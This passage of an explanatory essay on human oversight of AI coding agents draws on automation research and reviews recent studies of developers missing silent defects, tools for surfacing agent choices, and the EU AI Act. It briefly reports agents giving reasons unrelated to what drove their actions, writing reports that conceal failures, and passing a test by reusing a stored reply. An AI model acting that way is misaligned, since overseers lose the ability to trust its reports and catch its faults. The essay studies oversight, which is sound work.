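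But intermediate automation has drawbacks. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that kept all the routine benefits and avoided the losses after a failure. An operator who has to approve every action may also slow the system down, or approve everything without thinking. Keeping people involved in choosing actions makes most sense when they will have to take over and the routine gains from full automation are small.

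To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Kessel and Wickens's experiment supports this idea, since their students monitored the system better after controlling it. However, the students had practised for three days and switched to monitoring immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how often an experienced operator needs to practise. Manual control also exposes the real system to more human error. A simulator avoids that risk, but it needs to be realistic for operators to learn fast, precise reactions.

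Displays that show what the automation is doing, and what it will do next, should restore some of the lost prediction errors. If an autopilot shows that it is about to level off at 3,000 metres, the pilot can notice when it doesn't. The leaking tank would be easier to diagnose if the operator could see the valve setting as well as the level. Four experiments that Gawron describes offer some indirect evidence for this approach. People playing a collision avoidance game did worse when they had to predict and adapt to the automation, and better when it adapted to them. But Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the effect of failures, perhaps because they had too few experiments. Displays also help only if operators look at them, and Bainbridge expected operators to stop looking if the automation hardly ever failed.

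A clear warning is more dependable for faults that the designer can anticipate than for faults that nobody anticipated. In the study of autopilots that stopped responding, a caution light reduced the number of failures that pilots missed.

Training with failures can prepare people for some of those. The takeover studies found that drivers reacted faster after an earlier takeover, and the flight simulator studies in the previous section found that participants missed fewer events outside the window after a first surprise. In both cases, people may have done better only because they expected another event in the same session. Nobody can train operators for an unknown fault, but Bainbridge argued that operators can practise general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. Making the real automation fail more often to provide this practice would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting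 it.

### When the whole system is safer anyway

Automation can make a system safer even if its operators become worse at rescuing it. Suppose people controlling a process by hand make a harmful error in one operation in 1,000, while automation fails in one in 5,000. Suppose well-practised supervisors rescue the process after 80% of those failures, but unpractised ones after only 40%.

| Arrangement | Errors or failures in 100,000 operations | Rescued | Harmful outcomes |
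|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 100 | – | 100 |
| Automation with unpractised supervisors | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Automation with practised supervisors | 20 | 16 | 4 |

An experiment that tested only recoveries would show that the unpractised supervisors were half as good as the practised ones. It would miss the fact that they need to recover far less often than manual operators make harmful errors. More generally, automation reduces the number of harmful outcomes when

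automation's failure rate × (1 − chance of rescue) < harmful error rate under manual control

With unpractised supervisors, the automation in this example would have to fail about once in 600 operations to be as harmful as manual control. The same comparison applies to the endoscopy result. Randomised trials have found that AI assistance raises adenoma detection while in use, so patients as a group may still benefit, depending on how large that gain is and how often doctors have to work without the AI.

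This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to abandon automation because it makes operators less skilled, but it is weaker where the failure rate is uncertain. A thousand operations without a failure can't establish that automation fails only once in 5,000. The chance of seeing no failures would be about 82% at that rate, but it would still be 37% if the rate were five times as high. Automation may also fail more seriously than people do, or in the same way at many sites at once, in which case counting failures isn't enough. Training supervisors can be worthwhile even where automation is clearly safer. In the example, it would prevent eight of the remaining 12 harmful outcomes.

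## Human oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans a task and carries it out using software tools. Suppose a developer asks one to add payments to a shop's website. The agent reads the existing code, decides what to change, edits dozens of files, runs some tests and reports that it has finished. The developer provides human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system and intervening to prevent harm or error.

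Overseeing an AI agent is a form of supervisory control, and the website it works on is a dynamic system because each change builds on earlier ones. But overseeing an agent differs from supervising an industrial plant, and most of the differences make it harder.

Much of what an overseer knows about an AI agent's work comes from the agent itself, which writes the code, the summary and often the tests. Gauges in an industrial plant, by contrast, measure the process independently of its controller. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

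Developers may also lack feedback on an agent's work. Operators can see within minutes that a reactor is too hot, but code that mishandles refunds can look correct and run for months before a customer asks for one. Until then, the developer has no prediction error to learn from. The target is also less clear than one like "produce 9,000 tons". A request to "add payments" leaves many choices open, and the agent may make them without telling the developer.

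Past cases are also less helpful for overseeing AI agents. The sugar factory followed the same rule on every trial, but a company may replace the model inside an agent, and each task may be new. An overseer could easily decide that a new version is reliable before learning where it goes wrong.

A developer can often stop an agent, read every line it wrote, test a copy and restore the previous version. Operators of a physical plant such as a reactor can't restore an earlier state in this way, and neither can a developer after an agent has sent a payment or deleted a database that has no backup.

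### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and nearly all used agents several times a week. They described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits in advance, for example by listing files the agent must never delete
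- planning the task with the agent, often by splitting it into small parts that they could test separately
- watching the agent while it worked
- reviewing the result

The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Their tasks were small, so the agent soon finished. Correcting it halfway was also unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. The developers therefore exercised much of their control before the agent began. Similarly, Brehmer's fire chief has to give orders early when the units are slow to act.

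Developers talked most about reviewing the agents' code, which was hard because they hadn't written it. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. If they asked for a correction, the agent might change other things too, so they had to review everything again. They reviewed more closely when more was at stake. One developer approved every line of code that went into a shared system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

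To save time, they relied on four shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues describe. The left column lists the shortcuts, and the right column gives a situation in which each would fail.

| Shortcut | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault |
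| Skim the code and the agent's summary | The fault is in a detail |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer doesn't know enough to recognise a fault |

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But two agents may make the same mistake for the same reason, such as an ambiguous request.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Hoc and Amalberti made a similar point about skilled operators, who settle for acceptable performance. But interviews can't measure how many faults developers miss by taking these shortcuts. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, and someone whose agent works for hours may have more reason to watch it.

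### How silent defects get past people

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss faults in an agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately. Others realised only afterwards, and one said that discovering the AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Several had kept approving steps or replying that something didn't work, without thinking much about the content.

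The main experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third, in varying order. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their work. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while code with a visible failure did not, and a comment explained why. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent.

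Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the average depends as much on which defects were chosen as on the people. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

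In the billing task, for example, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty code ignored refunds.

| Test | Total from correct code | Total from faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| One charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| One cancelled charge of $50 | $0 | $0 |
| One charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test can reveal the defect. Someone who ran the first two a hundred times might feel thorough but would learn nothing about refunds. Operators face the same problem when they try to separate the effect of an input from drift.

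Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as reading code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect. People can do well on the first two and still fail on the third, usually because none of their checks could have revealed the defect. The table shows how far people got.

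| What happened | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Yet participants did some checking beyond what was required in 65 of the 71 cases. An employer who recorded only whether staff had tested the agent's work would have judged nearly all 71 cases satisfactory.

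Participants' confidence was an equally poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they caught.

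They also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those in which they missed it (5.8 minutes), though they must have spent some of the extra time repairing it. When they succeeded, they spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measures of their eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

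After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks as often as before but were better at recognising defects. Seeing the results may have taught them what to look for. It may also have made them suspicious, since one participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". In signal detection theory, that would be a lower threshold. Researchers would need to know how often participants wrongly suspected correct code to distinguish this from an improvement in sensitivity.

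A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as renewed attention that soon faded. Fading attention alone would not explain a drop to 9%, though, because people fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Chance probably accounts for part of the drop, since those 11 cases came from only six people.

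The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said this was why they hadn't tried harder. People might check more carefully at work. But these participants knew exactly what the code was supposed to do and had only one function to examine, which makes a fault easier to find than in a large project.

### Pointing people to the agent's choices

If people don't know what to check, they might use another program to find it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could pick out an agent's consequential choices and show the evidence for them. Such choices include dropping incomplete records from an analysis or changing how a result is scored. They may be reasonable, but the user should know about them.

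Their benchmark has three sets of 100 examples. In the first, the researchers deleted some requirements from a program's description, and the model had to identify the program behavior that the description no longer covered. In the second, they changed each program in five ways that violated its description but still passed the existing tests. The third comes from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model was given only the record from before the objection and had to identify the choice that caused it.

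Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organises this material. For each activity in a session, it groups the records under what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported, with a link to the original source. Fixed rules do the grouping, so no language model can introduce mistakes at that stage. A language model then reads the organised record and decides which choices to raise with the user.

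In the real sessions, the tool helped all eight models find at least one of the right pieces of evidence more often, in 37% to 61% of cases compared with 34% to 55% when they read the original record. Long records, where an overseer most needs help, were harder. Three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of records and 42% on the longest third. The tool raised the average on the longest third to about 53%.

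The researchers also connected the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, data meant for checking a model had leaked into the training data and inflated the model's score. In another, a test of an internet connection had passed only because the agent reused a stored reply. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. These selected cases illustrate how such a tool works, but five of them aren't enough to estimate how often it would help.

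The benchmark's answers depend on users' objections, so the set of real sessions leaves out choices that users never noticed, which are the ones they most need help with. The scores also measure what a model can find, but showing people the evidence won't always be enough. In the programming experiment, participants produced evidence of a defect five times without recognising what it meant.

### Monitoring and intervention

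*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for deciding what overseers need. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in fields including computer science, psychology and law. It describes oversight as a feedback loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene and then monitor the result. The two basic activities are monitoring and intervention, each with its own conditions for success.

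| Activity | Condition | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Availability | Does the overseer have the right information? |
| Monitoring | Detection | Can they notice it? |
| Monitoring | Interpretation | Do they understand what it means? |
| Intervention | Capability | Do they have the skill, authority and willingness to act? |
| Intervention | Feasibility | Is there an action that would work in this situation, at an acceptable cost? |

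The programming experiment fits this scheme fairly well. Most failures were of availability, five were of interpretation and four came at the intervention stage. But in the scheme, information mostly comes from the system and its displays. In the experiment, people had to create it themselves by thinking of the right test, and the overseer of an agent will often have to do the same.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI report, a system designer might notice that accuracy is falling across many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might demand changes to meet legal requirements. The designer's layer could be especially useful for agents. A user who sees one billing program may never discover the problem with refunds, but someone who compares hundreds of the agent's programs could find a pattern.

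They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applying it revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the framework can help people find gaps in an oversight plan, but not that plans based on it prevent more harm. They also accept that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time, and that such systems may need built-in limits before anyone uses them.

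### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and monitor it for anomalies. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (Mishcon de Reya). Finally, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state (activeMind.legal).

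These rules don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. It lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Article 14 probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, but it would probably cover an agent that ranked job applicants.

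The experiment with silent defects suggests that companies could meet the requirement about automation bias without reducing the bias much. Its participants had read that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but one of them still said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". A stop button may also not be enough, because stopping an agent that has changed only half of the files it was going to change may leave a program that no longer works. A safe stop also needs a way to undo what the agent has done.

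### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight of agents undermines itself. Agents produce more material than people can read, and they ask for approval so often that users learn to give it automatically. Users also get less practice in the work they are supposed to judge, so "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to agents.

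They add that poor oversight could also make later versions of the agents worse, because developers may use people's approvals to train them. If a careful overseer approves 95% of correct work and 20% of faulty work, training on those approvals gives the agent a strong incentive to work correctly. A tired overseer who approves 95% of both gives it no such incentive. If the tired overseer is also more likely to approve a confident summary, training will reward confident summaries whether or not the work is sound.

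There is good evidence for some of these steps, but less for the argument as a whole. People miss faults that look plausible, and developers use shortcuts, although Passi worked on both the interview study and this paper, so the two aren't entirely independent. The evidence that people's abilities decline as they use AI comes mainly from users' own reports and from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. In the programming experiment, people who often handed complex tasks to AI were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did, but the comparison was small and didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't rule out a decline. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and it is a reasonable prediction.

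Gaube and colleagues argue instead that oversight fails because organisations design it badly, though they accept that it can fail easily and that using AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this argument. Most of their remedies concern design, although their title sounds pessimistic. They suggest that people write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's, that agents stop for approval only before consequential actions, and that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

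They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, which would let an organisation measure effective oversight directly. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and finds 12 real errors in the same period. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.4 = 30 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 18. But in the programming experiment, people caught between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so planted errors that are too easy to find would greatly overstate how many real errors a reviewer catches. Such tests are also a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge staff.

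Participants in the programming experiment did better in the second round, after seeing which of their solutions had failed, which gives the design case some support. Most overseers never get such feedback, but an organisation could provide it. None of these studies tested whether feedback, enforced breaks or any other remedy keeps oversight effective for months. The design case is most convincing where someone can eventually tell whether the work was correct, as with code. A strategy report or a legal argument may have no clear answer against which to score the reviewer.

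People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This difference doesn't show that people can't learn, though their mistakes may do more harm while they are learning.

### What carries over from research on dynamic systems

Some findings about control have direct support from studies of agents, while others rest only on a similarity between the two situations.

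| Finding from earlier research | Evidence from overseeing agents |
|---|---|
| People can be confident and wrong | Direct: high confidence in 79% of the silent defects that people failed to fix |
| Only some tests can separate two explanations | Direct: in most failures, no test could have revealed the defect |
| Knowing how a system works helps people control it | Indirect: better programmers fixed more defects, but they may differ in other ways |
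| People check less after repeated success | Weak: users' own reports and a comparison with six people in one group |
| Practice at the controls makes people better at monitoring | Analogy only |
| People miss more during a long watch | Analogy only |
| More automation improves routine work but makes recovery from failures worse | Analogy only |
| People overcorrect when they forget actions that haven't yet taken effect | Analogy only |

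Some of these analogies are more reliable than others. The analogy with long watches is probably the weakest, because developers rarely watch agents. They review finished work, which is a different task from waiting for a pointer to jump. The analogy with delays is plausible when an agent works for a long time. A user who sees no progress and sends a second instruction may end up with two corrections for one problem, like the shopkeeper who ordered the same goods three times. But many agents can show what they are currently doing, which gives the user more information than the stock figure gave the shopkeeper.

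Kessel and Wickens found that steering a system by hand makes people better at monitoring it later, which suggests that developers should keep writing some code themselves. However, the students in that experiment practised on the same system they later monitored, whereas a developer who writes code by hand learns about programming and the project but not about how the agent tends to fail. To test directly whether writing code helps developers monitor an agent, researchers could have one group write part of a project by hand for several weeks while another group only reviewed an agent's work on it, and then give both groups the same silent defects to find.
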